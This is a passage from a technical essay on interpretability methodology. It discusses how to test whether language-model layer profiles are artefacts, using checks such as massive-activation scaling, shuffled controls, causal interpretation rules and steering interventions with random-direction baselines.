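Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores can rise with model size simply because wider layers score higher by chance and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs of one model, recomputed the scores, and rescaled the real score relative to the shuffled scores. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correction lowered the correlation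 between the language model's capability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that, like RSA, takes all pairs of inputs into account, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap in nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between inputs.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of that loss to the correction. When the correction is applied to the best match over all layers, it subtracts an amount that depends on the layers with the highest chance level, and that amount can grow faster than the score. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. The trend in CKA kept its sign when the layers were fixed in advance, at mid-depth or at the end. They regard global convergence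 as an open question.

High similarity need not come from learning, either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.612 for trained language models and 0.864 for randomly initialized ones.

Researchers disagree partly about what has to match for models to count as converging. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations among inputs from agreement in distances, and Shi and colleagues rank the criteria by strength. If one layer's distances are a stretched version of another's, in the same order, each input has the same nearest neighbors in both layers, but CKA can be low. The MLEM for the 43 models uses only the order of the distances, so it would also give two such layers the same profile. A profile covers only what the listed features predict, so similar profiles are weaker evidence of convergence than a matching order of distances.

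Jalouzot and colleagues read their results as partial support for the hypothesis. Different architectures can have similar profiles, but the similarities follow family and generation, and larger models don't all approach a single endpoint. The second MLEM can't really test the part about size, however, because it works with *differences* in size. Suppose profiles scatter independently around a common point, small models at a typical distance of 3 and large ones at a distance of 1, which is strong convergence:

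| Pair | Difference in size | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two small models | none | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Two large models | none | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One of each | large | 9 + 1 = 10 |

With equal numbers of the two kinds of same-size pairs, their average is also 10. The difference in size then predicts nothing, so its importance would be zero. Release date has the opposite problem, because its high importance means that profiles change over time, which they could do without getting closer to one another. A direct test would check, separately for older and newer generations, whether the distances between families shrink as both models in a pair get larger.

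## Checking whether a profile is an artefact

An orderly layer profile can still be an artefact of a few units with large activations, the choice of vector or the templates used to write the sentences. Four checks catch most of these problems. The check on scale comes first because rescaling the units changes every distance and every $R^2$, so any checks done before it would have to be repeated.

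### A few large units

One well-known depth profile was an artefact of scale. Vectors from the last layers of BERT, GPT-2 and similar models matched human ratings of word similarity poorly, which suggested that those layers had lost information about word meaning. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced the poor match to a few units. When they standardized each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones.

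Their test is easy to copy. They computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens, removed the units that contributed most, and computed the similarities again. The squared correlation between the two sets shows how much of the measure survives:

| Layer | One unit removed | Three units removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
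| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions. A researcher using an MLEM can run this test on the Euclidean distances between the study's own sentences. If the correlation is low, the profile mostly reflects the removed units.

The dominant units in these models reacted strongly to periods and to the first position in the text. The MLEM studies take their sentence vectors from these same places. They use BERT's CLS token, which comes first, and the final period in the comparison of 43 models. Taking every vector from the same kind of token helps, because a value that all sentences share cancels out of Euclidean distance. But small fluctuations in a huge value can still dominate the distance. In a layer of 4,096 units, suppose one unit averages 1,000 and varies by 1 percent, which gives it a variance of 100. If every other unit has a variance of 0.01, that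 one unit accounts for about 70 percent of the total variance.

Values this extreme occur in recent models and are called *massive activations*. They appear in fixed units, mostly at the first token or at delimiters, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early layers add the large values, the middle layers carry them almost unchanged, and layers near the end cancel them. In Qwen3-8B they appear in layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36, the last two. A profile affected by them could change abruptly at both points and stay level in between. That pattern is easy to mistake for linguistic processing in the middle layers.

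A different architecture doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the information used to predict the next token. The outliers formed again inside that channel. Sun and colleagues suppressed such outliers without making the model's predictions worse by changing how it normalizes its layer vectors, but most released models don't have that change.

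Jalouzot and colleagues compared 43 models, including Qwen3-8B. They used plain Euclidean distance and don't mention standardizing the units, so repeating the fits on standardized units would be a useful test of their profiles.

### How standardizing changes the ranking

In a hypothetical layer with two units, grammatical number shifts the first unit by 4 and tense shifts the second by 1.6 over a balanced set of sentences. Other sentence properties bring the total variance to 100 in the first unit and 1 in the second.

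| | Number | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Squared shift, original units | 16 | 2.56 |
| Share of the layer's variance, original units | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Squared shift, standardized units | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Share of the layer's variance, standardized units | 2% | 32% |

In a regression on activations, standardizing the units makes the pooled $R^2$ equal to the unweighted average of the units' scores. Grammatical number leads by a factor of six before standardizing, but tense leads by a factor of sixteen afterwards.

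Standardizing has costs of its own. It also divides out the variance that the features themselves create. If a yes-or-no feature shifts a unit by $s$ and everything else gives that unit a variance of 1, the squared shift after standardizing is

$$\frac{s^2}{1 + s^2/4}$$

which never exceeds 4. A shift of 2 becomes 2, and a shift of 20 becomes 3.96, so a hundredfold difference in squared length shrinks to a twofold one. A profile is supposed to measure prominence, and this flattens the most prominent features.

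Units that barely vary also gain as much influence as the others. The result depends on the individual units, so rotating the layer would change it. Since every layer has the same total variance, the profile can no longer show whether a feature's shift grows with depth.

These drawbacks are easier to accept if the large units have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting single units to zero and measuring how much the model's word predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the units that dominated cosine similarity had very little effect. In BERT, the mismatch between a unit's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was milder, and zeroing a dominant unit often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. So large units may deserve less weight than raw distances give them, but there is no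 general case for ignoring them.

Researchers should fit the encoding model with and without standardizing the units, taking the means and standard deviations from the training sentences only. A ranking that holds in both versions doesn't depend on the units' scale. If the rankings differ, the researcher should publish both and identify the units responsible. A result from one dataset may not hold on another, even for the same model. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), similarity scores from LLaMA2 before and after standardizing had a rank correlation of 0.96 on naturalistic English sentences but only 0.65 on neutral ones.

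### Decoding from the same layers

A decoding probe guards against two misreadings of feature importance. One is to conclude from a low importance that the layer lacks the feature, as could happen with speaker identity in the speech-recognition model of Shen and colleagues. The other, which is more worrying, is to trust a high importance for a feature that no probe can recover. If a feature really improves held-out predictions of the layer vectors, a probe with enough data should recover it at least partly. If the probe recovers nothing, the importance probably comes from a correlated feature, a leak between training and test data, or chance.

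The usual control for a probe is to retrain it on shuffled labels. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) did this for 58 properties of English words, such as how concrete a word is or how early people learn it, measured mostly through human ratings and reaction times. They took word vectors from every layer of five encoders, which read text in both directions like BERT, and five larger left-to-right decoders, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

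For each property and layer, they drew 4,000 words, trained a ridge regression to predict the property from the word vector, and computed $R^2$ on held-out words. They repeated this ten times, then did the same with the property's values shuffled among the words. Their main score, *selectivity*, is the difference:

$$R^2_{\text{selectivity}} = R^2_{\text{true labels}} - R^2_{\text{shuffled labels}}$$

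With shuffled labels, $R^2$ ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, which makes selectivity (the true-label score minus the shuffled-label score) hard to interpret. A negative score means that the probe fitted noise. If two layers both reach 0.40 with the true labels but −0.05 and −0.35 with shuffled ones, their selectivities are 0.45 and 0.75, so the layer where the probe overfits more gets the higher selectivity.

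The choice of score also affected which layers ranked best. In the encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 30 percent of the best layers by plain $R^2$ but only 7 percent by selectivity. It is safer to report plain $R^2$ and use the shuffled scores as a threshold, for instance by checking whether the real score exceeds 95 percent of them.

An encoding model needs a shuffled control too. The researcher shuffles whole rows of labels among the sentences and refits the model. This preserves the correlations between features, and held-out $R^2$ should be about zero or slightly negative. With token data, all tokens of a sentence have to receive their labels from the same other sentence, because shuffling tokens separately would hide a leak between the training and test sets. If tokens of one sentence are in both sets, the regression can use the borrowed labels to identify the sentence,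 which raises $R^2$ above zero and reveals the leak.

### The best layer depends on the vector

Tikhomirova and Wulff also varied how they obtained each word's vector:

| Method | Input to the model |
|---|---|
| Isolated | the word alone |
| Template | "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" |
| Averaged | 50 sentences from web text that contain the word, with the 50 vectors averaged |

Giving the word a context raised selectivity for every property, with a median gain of 0.11. It also made the depth profiles much flatter. Isolated words gave pronounced peaks, usually in later layers, while with context, selectivity stayed at 80 to 90 percent of its maximum over large parts of the network. The differences between methods were about as large as those between models, so a study with a single method could easily attribute to the model a pattern that comes from its input.

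The order in which the properties peaked was more stable than the positions of the peaks. Frequency and other measures of word use peaked early, and emotional and sensory properties peaked later. For the averaged vectors, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and above 0.70 for some pairs of models of the same type. Many of these properties overlap, such as frequency, familiarity and the age at which a word is learned, and the probes don't separate them.

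For a layer profile of sentences, the equivalent check is to repeat the analysis with a second sentence vector, such as the average over tokens. If the peak moves several layers, the researcher should say that its location depends on the vector. The order in which features peak may still be the same.

### From templates to natural text

Balanced sentences can't show the effect of a property they hold constant. All sentences in the relative-clause set have the same length, so its profiles don't measure how much length matters in ordinary text. The direct check is to label natural sentences with a parser, fit the same encoding model, and compare the features that occur in both datasets. This comparison requires conditional permutation because features of natural text are correlated. If a feature ranks high on the templates but loses its importance on natural text, while length or vocabulary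 becomes important instead, the claim about that feature should be narrower.

In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) predicted a different quantity, the *local dimensionality* of a layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors near a given text vary. They took 2,000 excerpts of natural text, each up to 100 tokens long, from the Pile, a large training corpus. They represented each excerpt by the vector of its last token, found its 1,000 nearest neighbors among 15,000 other excerpts, and estimated the dimensionality of those neighbors.

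A random forest predicted this number from 46 properties of the excerpt: 43 from a parser, such as the share of nouns or the depth of the syntax tree, and three measures of token frequency. For comparison, they trained forests on weighted counts of 46 frequent words, and on the model's log perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the excerpt. These are the held-out $R^2$ values:

| Model | Layer | Linguistic properties | Word counts | Log perplexity |
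|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 2 | 0.256 | 0.154 | −0.292 |
| | 16 | 0.505 | 0.274 | −0.077 |
| | 31 | 0.263 | 0.135 | −0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.246 | 0.098 | −0.266 |
| | 14 | 0.547 | 0.323 | 0.006 |
| | 27 | 0.432 | 0.239 | −0.105 |
| Apertus-8B | 2 | 0.270 | 0.130 | −0.063 |
| | 16 | 0.439 | 0.258 | −0.075 |
| | 31 | 0.311 | 0.193 | −0.114 |

The linguistic properties predict best in every row. Their lead over word counts is meaningful because both forests have 46 predictors, though Domenichelli and colleagues point out that 46 words are a deliberately small sample of vocabulary.

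The perplexity baseline understates how well perplexity predicts local dimensionality. In layer 14 of Qwen, the two have a rank correlation of 0.49. If the relationship is close to linear, a straight line would explain about 24 percent of the variance, but the forest explains less than 1 percent. Its trees split until their leaves hold as few as two excerpts, so with a single predictor they mostly fit noise. A linear regression would be a fairer baseline, although it would probably still score well below 0.547.

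The number of tokens had the highest importance in the early layer of all three models, as measured by shuffling one property at a time. In the middle layers, the share of common nouns ranked highest in Pythia and Apertus, and word length ranked highest in Qwen. Measures of syntax-tree depth and of the distance between linked words did not repeatedly rank among the top properties. Excerpts with many nouns and long words, such as technical abstracts, tended to have low dimensionality, while informal or narrative excerpts tended to have high dimensionality. Genre and topic could therefore account for part of the result.

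Local dimensionality can't confirm an importance profile. Suppose past tense moves every sentence by the same long vector, so that past and present sentences form two separate clouds of identical shape. An MLEM would give tense high importance, but tense wouldn't predict local dimensionality, because the neighborhoods inside the two clouds look the same. Conversely, the share of nouns can predict local dimensionality even if the layer has no direction for it. The study is evidence that linguistic properties are related to the shape of a layer on natural text, most strongly in the middle layers, but it can't show which properties separate the vectors.

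### Total fit and the best fit attainable

A profile should be reported with the encoding model's total fit, but noise in the target can lower that fit even when the features are well chosen.

Domenichelli and colleagues' target shows how much noise can matter. Estimates of dimensionality from a few neighbors are unstable, and $R^2$ rises as the neighborhood grows, although the language model, the layer and the predictors stay the same:

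| Neighbors | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, layer 2 | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.204 | 0.256 | 0.491 |
| Pythia, layer 16 | 0.171 | 0.327 | 0.457 | 0.505 | 0.515 |

With 1,000 neighbors, the middle layer is about twice as predictable as the early one. With 3,000, the two are almost equally predictable, and a second estimator of dimensionality ranks the early layer higher. A neighborhood of 3,000 contains a fifth of all the reference excerpts and is hardly local, so the smaller neighborhoods are better evidence for a middle peak. But the size of the peak depends on how the researcher measures the target.

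Layer vectors have no such measurement noise. What limits the fit is how much the vectors differ between sentences with identical labels, since no function of the labels can predict those differences. In a balanced dataset, the best attainable $R^2$ is

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\text{average } D_{ij}^2 \text{ for pairs with identical labels}}{\text{average } D_{ij}^2 \text{ for all pairs}}$$

If the two averages are 120 and 200, the listed features can explain at most 40 percent. An encoding model that explains 38 percent has used nearly all the information in its labels, so only new features would help. A model that explains 15 percent needs interactions between features or more training sentences.

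The formula needs pairs of different sentences with the same labels. The relative-clause set may have few such pairs, because its labels include the verb and the number, gender and frequency of each noun, which together nearly identify the sentence. If so, missing features are probably not the main reason for the low fit in the first and last layers of the 43 models. The distances in those layers may depend on which nouns the two sentences contain, and differences in number, gender and frequency capture this only roughly.

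An MLEM's only inputs are the differences between labels, so it has a lower ceiling. To estimate this ceiling, the researcher averages the distances of all training pairs with the same pattern of differences and uses these averages to predict the distances of the test pairs. If each of the 12 features is coded only as same or different, there are 4,096 patterns for 29.5 million pairs, or about 7,000 pairs per pattern. An MLEM that predicts much less accurately than these averages is missing interactions between features.

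Jalouzot and colleagues' best fit with a subset of BERT's units describes those units rather than the whole layer. The units have to be chosen using only the training sentences, because choosing the subset that best fits the test sentences inflates the measured fit.

### What to report with a layer profile

- The sentences, the coding of each feature, the correlations between features, and the number of columns in each block.
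- The token or average that supplies the layer vector, and whether the peaks move with a second choice.
- The distance or score, the share of variance in the five most variable units, and the feature ranking with and without standardizing.
- The number of training and test sentences, and confirmation that no sentence is in both.
- The total held-out fit of every layer, with the fit on shuffled labels and, where possible, the best fit attainable.
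- The kind of shuffle behind the importances, marginal or conditional, and their variation across samples of sentences.
- Decoding scores for the same features and layers, with their own shuffled control.
- The profile of an untrained copy and, if they exist, of retrained copies.
- The result on natural text, or a statement that the profile covers only the templates.

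## Testing whether the model uses what its layers represent

Readers tend to infer two causal claims from a layer profile. The first is that changing a property of the sentence changes the layer vector, and the second is that this change in the layer vector changes the model's output. An encoding model fitted to well-designed sentences is good evidence for the first claim. It contains no information about the output, so testing the second claim requires an intervention.

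### Rules for causal interpretation

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions each kind of model supports. They wrote about brain recordings, but their rules cover any encoding or decoding model trained on experimental data. For the units of a language model, the rules come to this:

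| The label describes | Encoding model | Decoding model |
|---|---|---|
| a property of the sentence, set by the researcher | A unit that varies with the label is an effect of the property. A unit that doesn't vary with it is not. | inconclusive |
| the model's output | A unit that varies with the label may be a cause of the output. A unit that doesn't vary with it is not. | inconclusive |

An encoding model gives a clear answer in both cases only if the researcher controls the property it models. Otherwise, a correlation between tense and a unit's activation could come from something that affects both. In natural text, for instance, news reports may use the past tense more often, so a unit that responds only to genre would correlate with tense. Generating sentences from templates rules this out, as long as the templates keep the other properties balanced.

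Decoding models are inconclusive because a unit can help a decoder without responding to the property being decoded. For example, if one unit responds to both tense and sentence length, and another responds only to length, a decoder for tense can use the second unit to correct the first for length.

Profiles are easiest to overinterpret in the row about outputs. Suppose a layer holds two copies of the subject's grammatical number, and later layers use only one to choose between "sees" and "see". Both copies vary with the chosen verb, but changing the unused copy doesn't affect the choice.

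The rules about units that don't vary with a label assume that effects never cancel exactly (*faithfulness*). Language can break this assumption. For example, if a unit responds only to whether two nouns match in number, its activation has zero correlation with the number of either noun in a balanced dataset, even though changing the number of either noun changes the activation. Using an encoding model without an interaction term for the two numbers, we would wrongly conclude that neither affects the unit.

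Weichwald and colleagues also combine the two kinds of model. If a brain signal varies with the stimulus but adds nothing to a decoder that has all the other signals, they conclude that the stimulus affects it only through those others. This rule is unreliable within a single layer. When two units hold exact copies of tense, neither adds anything to a decoder that has the other, so the rule would imply that tense affects each unit only through the other. Exact copies also violate faithfulness, and they are more likely in a network without noise than in a brain.

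### Do later layers respond more to larger distances?

The argument for treating a feature's importance as a sign that the model uses it depends on the distance between vectors. In their BERT study, Jalouzot and colleagues argue that nearby vectors are "more prone to confusion" because they have similar effects on later computation.

A simple readout shows what this argument leaves out. Let the output be a weighted sum of the layer's units, and let two features, each true of half the sentences, shift the layer vector in perpendicular directions:

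| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shift | 10 | 1 |
| Readout weight along that direction | 1 | 10 |
| Change in the output | 10 | 10 |
| Variance added to the layer | 25 | 0.25 |

Features A and B change the output equally, but A is 100 times as important as B when measured by $R^2$ on the layer vectors, and 10,000 times as important when measured by $R^2$ on squared distances.

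More generally, if $g$ is the gradient of an output score with respect to the layer vector, a small shift $s$ changes the score by about

$$g \cdot s = \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert s \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. The encoding model measures only the length of $s$. It has no access to $g$, which depends on the layers above.

Noise makes the distance argument stronger. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added in both directions, the readout multiplies both B's shift and its noise by 10. A cut at the midpoint then sorts almost every sentence correctly by A but only about 69 percent by B, as in the earlier probing example. This is a good reason to care about the distance between activity patterns in a brain, where neural activity is noisy. In a language model, such sorting errors arise only if other properties of the text spread the vectors along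 B's direction, and training can reduce that spread.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, compared variance with effect on the output in the smallest GPT-2. In blocks 3 to 8, he kept only the directions in which the layer vectors vary most and measured perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well:

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
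| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Losing 5 percent of the variance ruins the model's predictions. After block 3, two directions hold 90 percent of the variance, probably because a few units have massive activations, so 95 percent of the variance includes little of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another. This is strong evidence against using total variance to measure what the model uses. It's weaker evidence about linguistic features, because Salfati studied directions without examining what they represent.

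He explains this by saying that a direction's importance equals its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, which is the same point as the readout example. But he also reports that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, is roughly the same in all 768 directions. Importance would then be as concentrated as variance, and the eight directions with the most variance should have been nearly enough. The average may hide large differences in sensitivity between contexts.

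Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found such differences in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, and asked how much a small movement along a direction $v$ raises the probability of words that express the concept. To a first approximation, the change is a product of three factors:

$$\sigma_p(Jv) \times \sigma_p(r) \times \operatorname{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

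Here $J$ converts a change in the layer vector into changes in the scores of all tokens (the *logits*). The vector $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The vector $p$ contains the model's current token probabilities, which weight the standard deviations and the correlation.

- *Capacity*, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is how much the movement changes the output at all.
- *Responsiveness*, $\sigma_p(r)$, is how much room the context leaves for the concept to become more or less likely.
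- *Alignment*, the correlation, is whether the movement favors the concept's words or other words.

In any one context, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions (medians for the four models), or roughly 1 percent of the layer's dimensions. Those directions varied between contexts, which could reconcile this result with Salfati's flat average. The same shift can therefore change the output in one sentence and have almost no effect in another, which a profile that assigns each feature a single importance can't show.

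Their results also give some support to encoding models. For a yes-or-no feature in a balanced dataset, the direction that an encoding model learns is the difference between the two average layer vectors. These directions had about 90 percent more capacity than random ones, while the directions from linear decoding probes had 38 percent more. So the direction from an encoding model is a sensible place to start an intervention, even though the length of the shift doesn't predict the size of the effect.

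### Two features that a network uses equally

Nobody knows in advance how much each feature should matter to a language model's output. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks in which they had chosen each feature's role. The network described at the start computed its easy and hard features equally well, but the easy one explained about ten times as much of the variance in the last layer before the output.

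That layer feeds a linear readout, so the network is a trained version of the example above. If each feature moves the layer vector by a fixed amount, a tenfold difference in variance means the easy feature moves it about 3.2 times as far as the hard one. The readout must then weight the hard feature's direction about 3.2 times as heavily to give equally confident answers for both.

The gap also grew because the variance explained by the easy feature kept rising long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while the network was learning the hard one. The network mastered the easy feature almost at once, so better accuracy on it doesn't account for the rise.

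To find out how much the order of learning contributes, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature before adding the other:

| Training | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Both features together | the easy feature dominates |
| Easy feature first | about the same |
| Hard feature first | the gap narrows, but the easy feature still dominates |
| Hard feature first, counting all patterns of its four inputs | the gap disappears |

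The last row uses a different regression, which gives each of the 16 possible patterns of the four inputs its own column so that it can capture any function of them. The extra columns are needed because a network can use several methods to work out whether the sum of the inputs is odd. For example, it can first check whether pairs of inputs match, and the layer may hold those intermediate results instead of the final answer. Even this regression left a large gap when both features were trained together, so the order of learning and the variety of possible solutions both contribute.

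The same could happen with a linguistic feature that depends on several others. If a layer represents the grammatical number of each noun but not whether the numbers match, the importance of "match" will be low even when the model computes agreement correctly. Researchers can reduce this risk by including the components and their interactions in the feature list, if they know what those are.

Features that were rare in the training data also explained less variance. Lampinen and colleagues compared features present in 50 percent and 10 percent of the examples and suggest that the network learns the rarer ones later. Part of the difference arises because the same shift in the representation adds less variance when a feature is rare.

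Transformers had similar biases, and some additional ones. One set of small transformers read strings of letters and gave eight yes-or-no answers about them. Just before the output, features explained more variance if they were simpler or if the model had to report them earlier in its answer. Another set read English sentences generated from a grammar. The last layer of the encoder (the part that reads the input) mostly reflected sentence structure. Just before the output, the identity of the nouns explained much more variance than whether they were singular or plural.

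The likely reason is that the model has many possible nouns to choose from, but only two grammatical numbers, singular and plural. A layer profile in which vocabulary ranks above grammar near the output could therefore reflect how many alternatives the model has to choose between. But these transformers learned to answer questions about sentences rather than to predict the next word, so it is unknown how large the effect is in ordinary language models.

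The biases aren't regular enough to correct for. When the simple networks were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, some optimizers gave slightly more variance to the *hard* feature. Transformers trained on the letter strings didn't show this reversal.

To check whether the networks use the features their layers represent, Lampinen and colleagues computed, for one of the simple networks, the difference between the layer vectors predicted with a feature present and with it absent. Adding or subtracting multiples of this difference changed the network's answer about that feature for every test input, without changing its answers about the other feature. The one exception was that extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction affected the easy answers, but much smaller changes were enough to flip the hard answers.

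They also ran a small test like Salfati's. When they kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

Prominence did affect later learning. When new classifiers were trained on the finished layer and both features were highly predictive of the label, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. This evidence supports a narrower version of the distance argument, that a newly trained component picks up a feature more easily when the feature has a large shift.

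### Computing with encrypted features

*Representation biases*, the 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, uses *homomorphic encryption* to show how much a system's computations can differ from what its internal activity seems to represent. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and get an encrypted answer without decrypting anything.

A very simple version uses single bits, with 1 for the past tense and 0 for the present. A secret random bit is added to each label, and the result is recorded as 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd.

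| | Tense | Secret bit | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clause | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second clause | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum, even or odd | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The computer has access only to the last column. It adds the two stored bits and gets 1. Anyone who knows the secret bits can subtract their sum, 0, to get 1, which means the tenses differ. Each stored bit is as random as a coin flip, so tense explains none of its variance, and no decoder without the secret bits can recover tense from it. The system still compares the tenses correctly every time. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this from sums to any computation.

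This is a worst case that doesn't describe language models, which have no secret random bits and always produce the same layer vector for the same sentence. Lampinen and colleagues also note that computing this way is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason trained networks have simpler formats. But the example shows that low importance can't prove a feature is unused, even with perfect data and unlimited sentences.

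### Why representations still narrow the search

Analyzing a network's layers finds some of what the network uses and may miss the rest. The easy feature, which explained the most variance, did determine one of the network's two answers. The 2024 paper by Lampinen and colleagues says the biases limit the conclusions without invalidating them, and neither of their papers concludes that analyzing layers is pointless.

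Ignoring variance would not help, because a researcher who treated every direction as equally promising would mostly test irrelevant ones. The toy network gives two yes-or-no answers, and only two directions in its last layer can affect them.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also provides some evidence linking what a layer represents to how the model behaves. It examines steering vectors, which researchers add to a layer vector to push the model toward a behavior. Steering worked better when examples with and without the behavior were clearly separated along the line between their averages. The paper measures this separation with $d'$, the distance between the two averages divided by the spread along that line.

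This supports separation along one direction, which can be large even when it accounts for little of the layer's variance. For example, a shift of 1 that explains only 0.25 percent of a layer's variance has a $d'$ of 1 if the spread along that direction is 1, and of 10 if the spread is 0.1. Reporting $d'$ next to each importance takes almost no extra work, and $d'$ may better predict which interventions will succeed.

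Jalouzot and colleagues make a similarly limited claim in their comparison of 43 models. They point out that a small, localized mechanism could compute a feature perfectly even if that feature has little importance in the layer as a whole. They present MLEMs as a complement to causal and circuit-level work, which identifies the components that carry out a computation.

### From a profile to an intervention

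A profile can supply the hypothesis, and an intervention can then test it:

1. Choose a feature, a layer and a token from the profile.
2. Choose a behavior that depends on the feature and that the chosen token can influence.
3. Estimate the feature's direction by regression on the layer vectors of the training sentences.
4. Change the layer vectors of new sentences along that direction.
5. Run the remaining layers and measure the change in behavior.
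6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with control directions.

Step 3 needs a regression on activations because an MLEM discards directions. Step 4 has three common forms. With $u$ for the feature's direction scaled to length 1, $\bar h$ for the average layer vector and $h^*$ for the vector of a matching sentence with the other value of the feature:

| Intervention | New layer vector |
|---|---|
| Remove the feature | $h - [u \cdot (h - \bar h)]\,u$ |
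| Swap its value | $h + [u \cdot (h^* - h)]\,u$ |
| Add a shift of size $\alpha$ | $h + \alpha u$ |

Grammatical number is a convenient test case because English verbs agree with their subjects. After "The woman near the princesses", a model should prefer "sees" to "see". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this preference for singular over plural verbs with a single number. A simple score of this kind is

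$$\log P(\text{sees}) - \log P(\text{see})$$

The study changed features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Raising or lowering one of these features strongly affected the verb, but it was easier to get singular verbs by lowering it than plural verbs by raising it. An experiment that only raises or only lowers a feature could therefore overstate or understate its role.

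Logarithms also help when a concept's words are improbable. If the words have a total probability of $q$, the responsiveness in Shafran and Geva's formula is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 but only about 0.03 when $q$ is 0.001, so the same push raises the probability much less. The push's effect on the difference between the two verbs' log probabilities doesn't shrink in this way, because that difference depends only on their logits. The difference doesn't show whether the model would actually write the other verb, which is also worth reporting.

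The token a profile describes matters as much as the score. The profiles of the 43 models describe the period at the end of each sentence. In a left-to-right model, changing the period's vector can't affect a verb that came before it. To test verb agreement, the researcher has to refit the encoding model at the token just before the verb. A profile of the period can only predict effects on later text, such as the answer to a question about the sentence.

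Testing every layer and reporting the one with the largest causal effect would exaggerate that effect. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) avoids this by choosing a reference layer from the observational results alone, then measuring the effect of swapping activations only at that layer and its immediate neighbors. The observational effect extended over many layers, while the causal effect was concentrated near one. A broad peak in a depth profile may therefore include layers with little causal effect. However, the study measured the causal effect on a contrast inside the model, not on the model's output.

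### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough change to a layer vector will alter the output, so a feature's direction has to work better than a random one to show that the model uses the feature. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tried to make a model switch from one version of a fact to another, such as from an object's color in reality to its color in a painting. A hand-built direction succeeded in 48 percent of cases, and the results were stable across repetitions. But 20 random directions of the same length succeeded in 16 to 58 percent of cases, with an average of 40, so the hand-built direction's success rate was within the range of the random ones.

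A learned subspace with at most four dimensions then gave full control on held-out examples. The hand-built direction therefore failed because it was the wrong direction, not because the layer played no role.

Twenty random directions are enough to reveal a failure like this, but too few to establish a small effect. The smallest *p*-value that the permutation test formula can give with 20 directions is 1/21, or about 0.048.

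When the intervention removes a feature, random directions can be too weak a baseline. In a layer of 768 units with a total variance of 100, a random direction carries about 0.13 of the variance on average. A feature that is present in half the inputs and shifts the layer vectors by 3 carries at least 2.25, so removing it changes the vectors much more, whatever the feature represents. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models represent different languages, therefore adds a second baseline of high-variance directions found without language labels. The comparison shows whether an effect is specific to language or comes from changing any of the layer's dominant directions.

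The intervention should also leave unrelated behavior unchanged, as it did in Lampinen and colleagues' network. If removing grammatical number also causes tense errors, the researcher has damaged the layer more generally.

No way of removing a component is neutral. Salfati found that skipping one part of the last block of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing that part's output with its average raised it by 4.51, even though using the average is often considered gentler. An effect that appears with both methods is more convincing.

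### What adding and removing a direction can show

Adding a direction and removing it test different things. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language in which several models wrote, so the direction is sufficient to control the output. Removing the same direction had strong effects in some settings but never completely erased the language's identity, so the models also hold that information elsewhere. The best layer for steering also varied between models and language pairs, so a single peak in a profile would not have located it.

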